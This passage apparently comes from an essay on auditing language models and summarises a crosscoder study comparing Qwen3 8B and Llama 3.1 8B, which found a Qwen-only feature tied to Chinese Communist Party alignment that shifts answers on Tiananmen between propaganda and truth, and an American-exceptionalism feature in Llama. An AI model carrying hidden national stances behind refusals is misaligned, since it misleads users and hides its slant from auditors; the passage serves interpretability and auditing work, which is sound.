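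A recent result concerns national stances directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran the same text through both models, collected 100 million matched pairs of activations, and trained a program to rebuild the activations from a limited set of patterns, called *features*. Some features could help rebuild both models' activations, while others were reserved for one model. A feature reserved for Qwen therefore has to describe something in Qwen's activations that the shared features do not capture well.

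One feature reserved for Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen answer more truthfully. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama. Auditors can't score a stance from a refusal, so in this case the activations provided evidence that was missing from the answer.

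The method is better suited to finding leads than to confirming them. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automatic descriptions to help choose the promising ones, and earlier work had led them to expect the political ones. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, but narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. They found a similar Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but this is not independent confirmation because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3 8B.

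The paper makes no claim about whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data. Llama had its own national feature, for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Nobody is known to have ordered Meta to add it. If models commonly have such features, finding one will be no better evidence of tampering than finding a language gap, and an auditor will again need to know what is normal for untampered models.
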